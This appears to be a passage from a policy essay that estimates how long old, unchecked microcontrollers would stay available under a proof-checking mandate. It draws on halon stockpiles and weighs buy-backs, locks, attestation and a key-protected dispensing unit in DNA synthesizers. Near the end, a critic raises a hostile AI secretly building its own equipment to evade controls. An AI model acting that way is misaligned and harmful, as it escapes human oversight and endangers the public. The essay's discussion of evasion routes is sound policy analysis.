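At 100 million chips a year, the share and the draw matter most. Each changes the duration by a factor of about four, compared with two and a half for the loss rate. At one million a year, the loss rate matters most because most chips are lost before anyone needs them. With 2.2 billion usable chips and 10 percent losses, the loss rate becomes the biggest factor when the draw falls below about 56 million a year, which is close to the figure for Ukraine's drones. At the world's normal demand of 22 billion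 a year, the loss rate hardly matters.

The three numbers are not equally uncertain, though equal ranges make them look that way. The loss rate for chips in devices is probably between 5 and 20 percent a year, which corresponds to a mean life of 5 to 20 years. At a draw of 100 million chips a year, that range gives durations of 8 to 15 years. The usable share could easily be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, which gives durations of 2 to 31 years. The draw could be a few hundred chips a year or a hundred million, depending on who is trying to avoid the rule.

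Analysts should first decide whose use of the stock concerns them. If it is a state or a large industry, the most important thing to measure is the usable share of the stock. The total hardly matters for a small producer, so analysts should instead check whether that producer can find a few thousand suitable chips.

### What a constant loss rate gets wrong

The formula treats a new chip and a 30-year-old one as equally likely to disappear next year. On that assumption, if builders took none, about one chip in 220 would still be in its device after 54 years. Few owners keep a washing machine that long, and good evidence of chip reliability stops well short of that age.

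The opposite extreme is to assume that every chip leaves its device exactly ten years after shipment. If past shipments were steady, the chips' ages on the day the rule starts are spread evenly between zero and ten years, so the last of them leaves a device ten years later. If builders take chips of all ages equally, the duration is:

*T* = *L*(1 − e^(−*S*/(*LD*)))

Here *L* is the fixed life of ten years. The two assumptions give very different results when the draw is small:

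| Usable stock | Draw per year | Constant 10% loss | Exact ten-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 billion | 22 billion | 6.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 2.2 billion | 100 million | 12 years | 8.9 years |
| 2.2 billion | 1 million | 54 years | 10 years |

Real devices fall between these extremes. The results for large draws are fairly reliable at either extreme, but the 54-year result is not, because it depends on a small number of very old devices.

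But a builder who plans ahead does not need those devices. The builder could take 54 million chips, only 2.5 percent of the usable stock, out of circulation early and store them. That would supply a million chips a year for 54 years, if the chips stayed usable that long. When few chips are needed each year, the lifetime of stored chips is therefore a better guide to how long the stock would last than the lifetime of household appliances.

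### Popular types run out first

The formula also treats all usable chips as interchangeable, although a program for one type will not run on most others. Shortages can also affect some chips much more than others. Waiting times for STMicroelectronics' microcontrollers have reportedly passed a year, with severe shortages of chips for industrial control (Liu, 2026, *STMicro lead times top 1 year, boosting Taiwan chip makers*), even though the industry ships billions of chips a year.

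Suppose that builders take 100 million old chips a year and that half of this draw falls on a few popular types, which make up 5 percent of the usable stock. There are then 110 million of the popular chips and a draw on them of 50 million a year:

*T* = (1/0.1) × ln(1 + 0.1 × 110 ÷ 50) ≈ 2 years

If the builders can then switch to other types, the whole stock still lasts 12 years, but otherwise their supply ends after two. Popa reports that hardware makers are making a similar switch to older generations of memory because they cannot get enough of the newer ones. Switching microcontrollers takes more work than switching memory, but AI coding agents have reduced that work, so the total stock is becoming a better guide to how long the supply would last.

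### Higher prices bring out more chips

The usable share depends on price. *AI's memory crunch is giving battered smartphones a second life* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rising prices in the current memory shortage have made even broken phones worth salvaging.

Suppose that after five years, old microcontrollers become expensive enough to raise the usable share from 1 to 2 percent. If 100 million chips are used a year, about 940 million of the original 2.2 billion would be left. The higher price would make another 1.3 billion usable, which is 1 percent of the chips still in devices. The supply would last 17 years in total instead of 12, the same as if the share had been 2 percent from the start. Salvagers can therefore wait for prices to rise without shortening the supply, as long as they start collecting the additional chips before the first batch runs out.

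Small price rises would have little effect. The Taiwanese chipmaker Holtek raised its microcontroller prices by up to 20 percent this summer (Liu, 2026, *Holtek raises MCU prices by up to 20%*). That adds at most 20 cents to the price of a one-dollar chip, which pays for very little extra sorting and testing.

Higher prices can also slow the rate at which a stock is used. When the Club of Rome report's computer model allowed for rising costs and for users switching to other metals, a chromium supply with a nominal life of 400 years lasted 125 years, compared with 95 under steady growth in use. Drone makers would probably cut back less than the metal users did, because chips are a small part of a drone's price. Chinese drone exports in the first eight months of 2026 were worth $2.16 billion, or about $650 per drone. Six old chips at $5 each would cost $30, less than 5 percent of that. So a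 shortage would probably bring more chips onto the market without discouraging many builders, and the formula would underestimate how long the supply lasts.

### Buyers would hoard before the deadline

A rule announced in advance would give buyers time to stock up. Microcontroller customers brought deliveries forward into the first half of 2026 to avoid expected price increases (Liu, 2026, *Expected MCU price hike drives early 1H26 pull-ins*). Distributors have begun asking customers what they will need for all of 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity*). Urgent orders increased, but the industry has avoided a rush like the one during the pandemic (Liu, 2026, *MCU lead times stretch, but industry holds the line*). An approaching ban on unchecked chips would be a much stronger reason to buy early than a price rise.

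Hoarding adds chips to the stock and puts them where they hardly decay. Suppose that builders store one billion new chips before the deadline, less than 5 percent of a year's production. At a draw of 100 million a year, these would last ten years on their own. The order in which builders use the chips matters:

- If they use salvaged chips first and save the stored ones, the supply lasts 12 + 10 = 22 years.
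- If they use the stored chips first, losses reduce the salvageable 2.2 billion to about 810 million in the meantime. These last another six years, for a total of 16.

Salvagers could get a similar benefit by storing what they recover. If they collected 290 million chips a year at first, falling by 10 percent a year, then for over a decade they would collect more than the 100 million a year that builders needed. By storing the surplus, they could meet that need for about 27 years.

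Some hoarding would not help people avoid the rule. A maker of medical pumps might store ten years' worth of chips to avoid redesigning its product, and then use them all in its own pumps. An analyst should count such a reserve in the usable stock only if the chips are likely to leave the company through surplus sales or theft.

### Measurements that would replace the assumptions

Most of these assumptions could give way to measurements at modest cost.

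| Assumption | Value used | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in devices | 220 billion | Microcontrollers in a sample of homes, vehicles and workplaces |
| Usable share | 1% | How many chips in a random sample people can obtain, reprogram and run |
| Loss rate | 10% a year | Ages of chips when they reach recyclers and landfills |
| Draw | 1 million to 100 million a year | Output of the devices that the rule would cover |
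| Chips per device | 6 or 20 | Microcontrollers in dismantled drones and robots |

To estimate the usable share, a laboratory could take 10,000 microcontrollers at random from electronic waste, try to load a test program into each and record how many worked. If 100 did, the standard error would be about 10 chips, so the true share in that waste would probably lie between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, a far narrower range than the present 0.1 to 10 percent. But this test would measure only whether the chips work and accept a program. To learn how many chips people could obtain, investigators would also need to make test purchases at several prices and see how many matching chips sellers could deliver.

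The same sample could improve the estimate of the loss rate, because many chips carry a date code. A chip from 2014 that reaches a recycler in 2026 spent about 12 years in warehouses, devices and drawers. With enough dates, and shipment figures for each year, an analyst could work out what fraction of chips survives to each age and use those fractions instead of a constant 10 percent loss rate. Someone would need to repeat the reprogramming test every few years, because newer devices are more likely to contain locked chips.

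## What would shrink the supply or make it matter less

To make old chips run out sooner, a regulator could buy, destroy or track them, or keep them from crossing borders. It could also make them less useful by putting the proof check in a part of the dangerous machine that a builder cannot easily replace, or by having network operators and suppliers turn away devices that cannot prove they comply. For DNA synthesizers, a check inside the machine looks much more promising than any attempt to collect chips. Small drones are harder to control either way, because a builder can assemble one entirely from ordinary parts.

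### A production ban that left old stock in use

Halons are gases that put out fires but destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries stopped making them at the start of 1994, but owners could keep using what they had. UNEP, the UN's environment program, found no case for exemptions that year because stockpiled and recycled halon could cover essential uses. Production for fire protection ended worldwide in 2010, according to the industry paper *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world's existing halon resources*.

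Aircraft still depend on one type, halon 1301, to protect their engines and cargo holds. The treaty's advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), have estimated several times how much is left and when it will run out:

| Year of estimate | Total stock (tonnes) | Available stock (tonnes) | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036 to 2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032 to 2054 |
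| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030 to 2049 |
| 2026 | 31,661 | 4,170 to 8,592 | 2031 to 2039 |

From 2015 to 2022, the total fell by about 1,100 tonnes a year. At that rate, the remaining 34,310 tonnes would have lasted 31 years, until 2053. The panel expects a much earlier end because most of the halon is in systems whose owners still need it. When one of these systems leaks or goes off, the owner refills it from the available stock, which therefore accounted for the entire fall over those seven years.

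If the latest forecast is right, old halon will have met demand for 21 to 29 years after production ended worldwide. Earlier estimates were less reliable. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, reported a stock of 42,000 tonnes in 2002 and losses of 2,100 tonnes a year. At that rate the stock would have run out in 2022, but three quarters of that amount still exists.

Microcontrollers are harder to control than halon in some ways. A chip can be reused in one device after another, whereas halon is used up in putting out a fire. Halon users are also mostly law-abiding organizations, and airlines have their aircraft serviced at 123 major sites, which inspectors could visit. But chips are easier to control in that a builder needs particular types, while all halon 1301 is the same substance. Halon is therefore good evidence that a legal stock can outlast a production ban by decades, but little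 evidence of how long an illegal trade could last.

Halon fire extinguishers were hard to count once they were in private hands, and a chip inside a toaster is much harder to find than an extinguisher. In 2003 a member of the House of Lords asked how many halon extinguishers British individuals and one-person businesses had. The minister could offer only an industry estimate that 7.5 to 8 million hand-held ones had been in circulation in the mid-1990s (Hansard, 2003).

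### Buying old chips

A government could start by buying the roughly 12 billion unused chips held by makers and distributors. At the average price of $1.06, they would cost about $13 billion, a little over half of what the world spends on microcontrollers in a year. The government would have to limit the offer to chips made before a past date, or companies would make more to sell to it.

It would be cheaper to let manufacturers put the 12 billion chips in warehouses into ordinary products before the rule began, which would take about 200 days at the current rate of sales. If people could later recover one in a hundred, that would leave 120 million usable chips, scattered among products such as washing machines and toys.

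Buying salvaged chips from the public is riskier because it could increase the supply. Suppose the government pays $5 each for half of the 2.2 billion chips that builders could get from devices, at a cost of $5.5 billion. If the high price raised the usable share from 1 to 2 percent, there would be 4.4 billion usable chips, and 3.3 billion would remain after the purchase, more than the original 2.2 billion. The program would also leave behind a salvage industry that needed new customers.

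The government would also have to destroy what it bought. When the European Union ordered owners to remove most halon systems by the end of 2003, some of the gas went to the United States. The price there fell from more than $10 a pound to a little over $4, according to an early-2000s report archived by the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2015). An order to remove old equipment can therefore increase the supply elsewhere.

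If a government paid people to destroy chips, it could make the supply of chips for repairs uncertain. Halon has a similar problem. Companies can earn carbon credits by destroying it, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that the treaty's members now list this among the reasons why the future supply for aircraft is uncertain.

### Destroying chips at recycling plants

Governments could require recyclers to shred every circuit board. By the earlier estimate, about 6.8 billion discarded microcontrollers a year reach handlers who might salvage them, 3.2 billion of them in richer countries. If those countries enforced the rule perfectly, salvagers would lose almost half their supply.

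In practice, people would remove valuable chips before the boards reached the shredder. Halon is often removed from old ships before they are scrapped. A 2015 estimate suggested that scrapped ships could supply 200 to 300 tonnes of halon 1301 a year, but Bangladesh and India, which break up ships for scrap, reported only 22 tonnes over three years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel confirmed that cylinders often disappear before a ship arrives. Owners keep them as spares for other ships, thieves take them for resale, and some ports require their removal. Chips taken from a scrap board would be far easier to hide than a gas cylinder taken from a ship.

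The formula for how long the stock would last shows what such measures could achieve. The table starts from 2.2 billion usable chips and a loss rate of 10 percent a year:

| Change | Duration at 100 million chips a year | Duration at 1 million chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 54 years |
| Usable stock halved | 7 years | 47 years |
| Usable stock cut by 90 percent | 2 years | 31 years |
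| Loss rate doubled | 8 years | 30 years |

Halving the usable stock would set back an illegal industry on the scale of Ukraine's drone production, but it would hardly affect a small producer. In theory, doubling the loss rate would hurt small producers more than halving the stock would, but people would have to discard their devices after an average of five years instead of ten. A small producer could also avoid the effect by storing chips early.

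### Tracking and locking

Most cheap chips have no serial number to track, but a regulator could require dealers to report large sales of used chips. If the threshold were 1,000 matching chips, someone who needed ten million a year would have to make about 10,000 purchases of that size, which would be hard to hide. But a group that needed only 300 chips would never reach the threshold.

Permanent locks could reduce the usable share without anyone having to find the chips. If governments required device makers to turn on these locks from today, and the proof-checking rule began in ten years, about 81 billion of today's 220 billion unlocked chips (37 percent) would still be in devices. Devices made after today would contain only locked chips.

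This would cost far less than a buy-back, but it works only on chips that have such a lock, and many cheap ones do not. It would also prevent honest reuse. Someone who wanted to turn an old heating controller into a greenhouse controller would need approval from the original maker, which might no longer exist.

### Limits on exports of waste

The Basel Convention, the main international treaty on waste exports, has required *prior informed consent* for all electronic waste, hazardous or not, since amendments took effect on 1 January 2025. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any countries the waste passes through, and nobody may ship it until the importing country agrees in writing. Countries could previously trade some kinds of electronic waste without this procedure. The amendments do not bind countries that formally rejected them.

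A separate, stricter amendment on hazardous waste has been in force since 2019. Countries that have accepted it and belong to the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, must ban exports of hazardous waste to countries outside those groups. The ban does not cover electronic waste without hazardous parts.

These rules leave a large loophole for salvaged chips. The convention's guidelines count a removed component as equipment rather than waste if someone can test and reuse it. A container of scrap boards would need consent, but a box of working microcontrollers from the same boards might not, so the amendments could encourage traders to remove the chips before export. Countries also disagree on whether broken equipment sent abroad for repair is waste.

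The United States has not joined the convention, so members may trade this waste with it only under a separate agreement. Before the change, the Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* predicted that American exporters would lose markets and that disruption could last for weeks or months. The association represents recyclers, who had reason to emphasize the disruption, and a forecast of lost trade is weak evidence of how many chips people salvage. The European Union applied the new consent procedure to its imports and to exports to countries covered by the OECD's waste-trade rules.

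Even a strict export ban would do little to shrink the stock. If a quarter of the waste that people handle in poorer countries comes from abroad, and the ban stops all of it, hand salvagers would lose access to 900 million microcontrollers a year, or 13 percent of the 6.8 billion. With 100 million chips used a year, the usable stock would run out about a year sooner, if nobody salvaged the chips in the countries that kept their waste. A ban would also not affect the used equipment that Shenzhen's traders get from Chinese consumers.

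### Putting the check inside the machine

A regulator could also ignore the stock and concentrate on machines that are both dangerous and hard to build. DNA synthesizers are the clearest example. Omohundro suggested in 2024 that a synthesizer might make only sequences that a governing body had signed as safe. He did not describe the wiring, but one workable design would have these steps:

1. A laboratory submits a sequence, and the governing body approves it and adds a digital signature.
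2. A secure chip in the synthesizer checks the signature.
3. The chip sends commands to the unit that dispenses the chemicals. Each command carries a code calculated from a secret key.
4. The dispensing unit has its own copy of the key and does nothing unless the code is correct.

Someone could replace the machine's main controller with an old STM32F405, but that chip would not have the key. It could send commands, and the dispensing unit would not respond. More chips would not help. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all 220 billion microcontrollers in the world's devices could each try 100 million keys a second, trying every key would take:

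3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ (220 × 10⁹ × 10⁸) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds ≈ 490 billion years

The key has to be in the part that is hard to replace. If the dispensing unit responded to plain electrical signals, any suitable microcontroller could run it, however secure the original controller was. An inspector would therefore need to examine the dispensing unit as well as the main circuit board.

An attacker might try to read the key out of the hardware instead of guessing it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the machine detect tampering and erase its keys (*zeroization*). They also suggest a physical version, a device that destroys dangerous chemicals or biological materials when someone breaks in. They acknowledge that attackers could deliberately trigger such defenses to disable equipment.

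The signature also avoids the need to prove that a piece of DNA is safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool says such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Under Omohundro's more modest plan, the machine would only have to verify that a responsible body had approved the sequence. This would be much easier, but safety would depend on the judgment of the people who approve sequences.

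Old synthesizers would still be a problem. Omohundro pointed out that many suppliers sell synthesizers for a few thousand dollars with no control over what the machines make. But there are far fewer synthesizers than microcontrollers, and each is worth much more. If there were 100,000, buying them all at $5,000 each would cost $500 million, less than a tenth of the cost of buying back the 1.1 billion chips.

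Drones have no equivalent of the dispensing unit. A small drone needs a frame, a battery, motors, a radio and a motion sensor, all of which work with any suitable microcontroller. A regulator could require a key in every new motor controller, but a builder could make a motor controller from another old chip. The motor is made of magnets and wire coils, so there is nowhere in it to put a check.

| Machine | Part that is hard to replace | Could an old microcontroller get around a check in that part? |
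|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator | The accelerator chip | No |
| DNA synthesizer | The unit that dispenses chemicals | No, if the unit requires a key |
| Industrial robot | Precise joints and their motor drives | Sometimes, if a skilled builder can replace the drives |
| Small drone | None | Yes |

In the earlier comparison of four groups of devices, drones needed 90 million of the 108 million chips used each year, and robots needed the other 18 million. Checks inside robots could therefore reduce that demand by at most a sixth. But the number of chips is a poor measure of danger, because a single misused synthesizer could do more harm than a great many drones. Synthesizers are also the machines that such checks would protect best.

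### Refusing service to unchecked devices

Network operators could require every device to prove that it has a checker before it connects. The operator would send the device a random number, to stop anyone from replaying an earlier answer, and a secure part of the device's chip would sign the number together with a record of the program it was running. The operator would then verify the signature. Old chips would fail because they have no key that the operator recognizes.

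Companies that run large AI models could also answer only devices that pass the test, which would stop old chips from getting commands from those models. Suppliers of maps, flight permissions or laboratory chemicals could apply the same test.

The method has two large gaps. A drone that follows a stored route or takes orders over a private radio link needs no outside network. A builder could also connect an old chip to a device that passes the test, such as a new phone. The operator would see a valid signature from the phone but learn nothing about the machine connected to it.

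A sudden change would hurt innocent owners most. By the earlier rough estimate, about 48 billion of today's microcontrollers are in connected devices. If network operators refused them all on the first day, heating systems, medical monitors and electricity meters could lose their connections. If operators accepted existing devices for ten years, normal losses would reduce the number to about 18 billion, but people avoiding the rule could also use the network during that time.

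### The proponents' case, and the different specification

Tegmark and Omohundro expect individual checks to work better as part of a network. Devices that monitor one another could detect an intrusion that a single device would miss, and rules called *provable meta-contracts* would control who could change the specifications. They consider large costs acceptable and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

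By that standard, replacing every old microcontroller might even be affordable. At $1.06 per chip and $20 of labor to install it, replacing all 220 billion would cost about $4.6 trillion. But at today's rate of production, making the new chips would take ten years, even if every chip made went to replacements. By then, owners would have discarded most of the old devices anyway, so a replacement program would gain little over ordinary turnover unless chipmakers built many more factories.

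Omohundro wrote in 2024 that society was unlikely to replace its insecure controllers, such as those that run power grids and railways, until a major event forced it to. He wanted detailed plans ready for that moment, and he expected a dangerous transition in which older systems would remain open to attack.

If he is right, the stock of unchecked chips will not begin to shrink for some time, because new ones will keep replacing those that people throw away. A rule that followed a disaster might come with little warning, which would leave less time for hoarding but also less time for hospitals and railways to prepare.

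Critics of the scheme have raised the more basic objection that someone could write a harmful specification, such as one under which an aircraft flies into any building its owner chooses, and prove that a program meets it. Proponents answer that the public would choose the specifications, and the checker would accept proofs only for approved ones. A new chip would therefore not run the harmful program, even with a valid proof.

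That answer fails for old chips, which have no checker. It holds only where the builder needs a part with a built-in checker, such as an accelerator or a synthesizer's dispensing unit. Another critic suggested that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He thought networks of trusted sensors might help countries detect such sites, but said he did not yet understand well how this would work.

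### What repairers and owners would lose

Most people who want an old microcontroller need it to repair something. By the earlier estimate, about 560 million chips in devices could fail each year. If owners repaired one in ten of those devices with an identical old chip, they would use 56 million chips a year, nearly as many as Ukraine's drone makers would need. Making old chips scarce would therefore affect repairers as well as criminals, who are more likely to have a secret supply.

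A new chip with a proof checker could replace some failed microcontrollers, but the old program has no proof. Someone would have to write one, and might first have to recover the program if its maker had gone out of business. AI systems could make both tasks much easier. Engineers would still need to test a repaired hospital pump.

Governments could keep a reserve for such cases. The Australian Government releases halon from its national stockpile only for approved essential uses with no practical alternative. In 1998 it calculated that these uses would require 250 tonnes of halon 1301 and 70 tonnes of halon 1211. A similar reserve of microcontrollers could supply hospitals and railways after ordinary sales ended. But it would have to hold thousands of types, and illegal builders would want the chips in it.

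If the reserve ran short, owners would ask for permission to make more, as is now happening with halon. New aircraft still need about 175 tonnes of halon a year, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, and in 2025 aerospace manufacturers urged the UN's aviation agency to explore an exemption that would allow new production. A similar exemption for microcontrollers could defeat the rule. Exempting one percent of today's output would allow 220 million new unchecked chips a year, more than twice the largest illegal draw considered here.

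A safer exemption would cover only spare parts whose programs can't be changed. A washing-machine controller with its program built into the chip's wiring, as in some toys, would keep the machine running but couldn't be reprogrammed to fly a drone. This would work best for common appliances, because designing a special chip makes little sense for a machine with only a few hundred owners.
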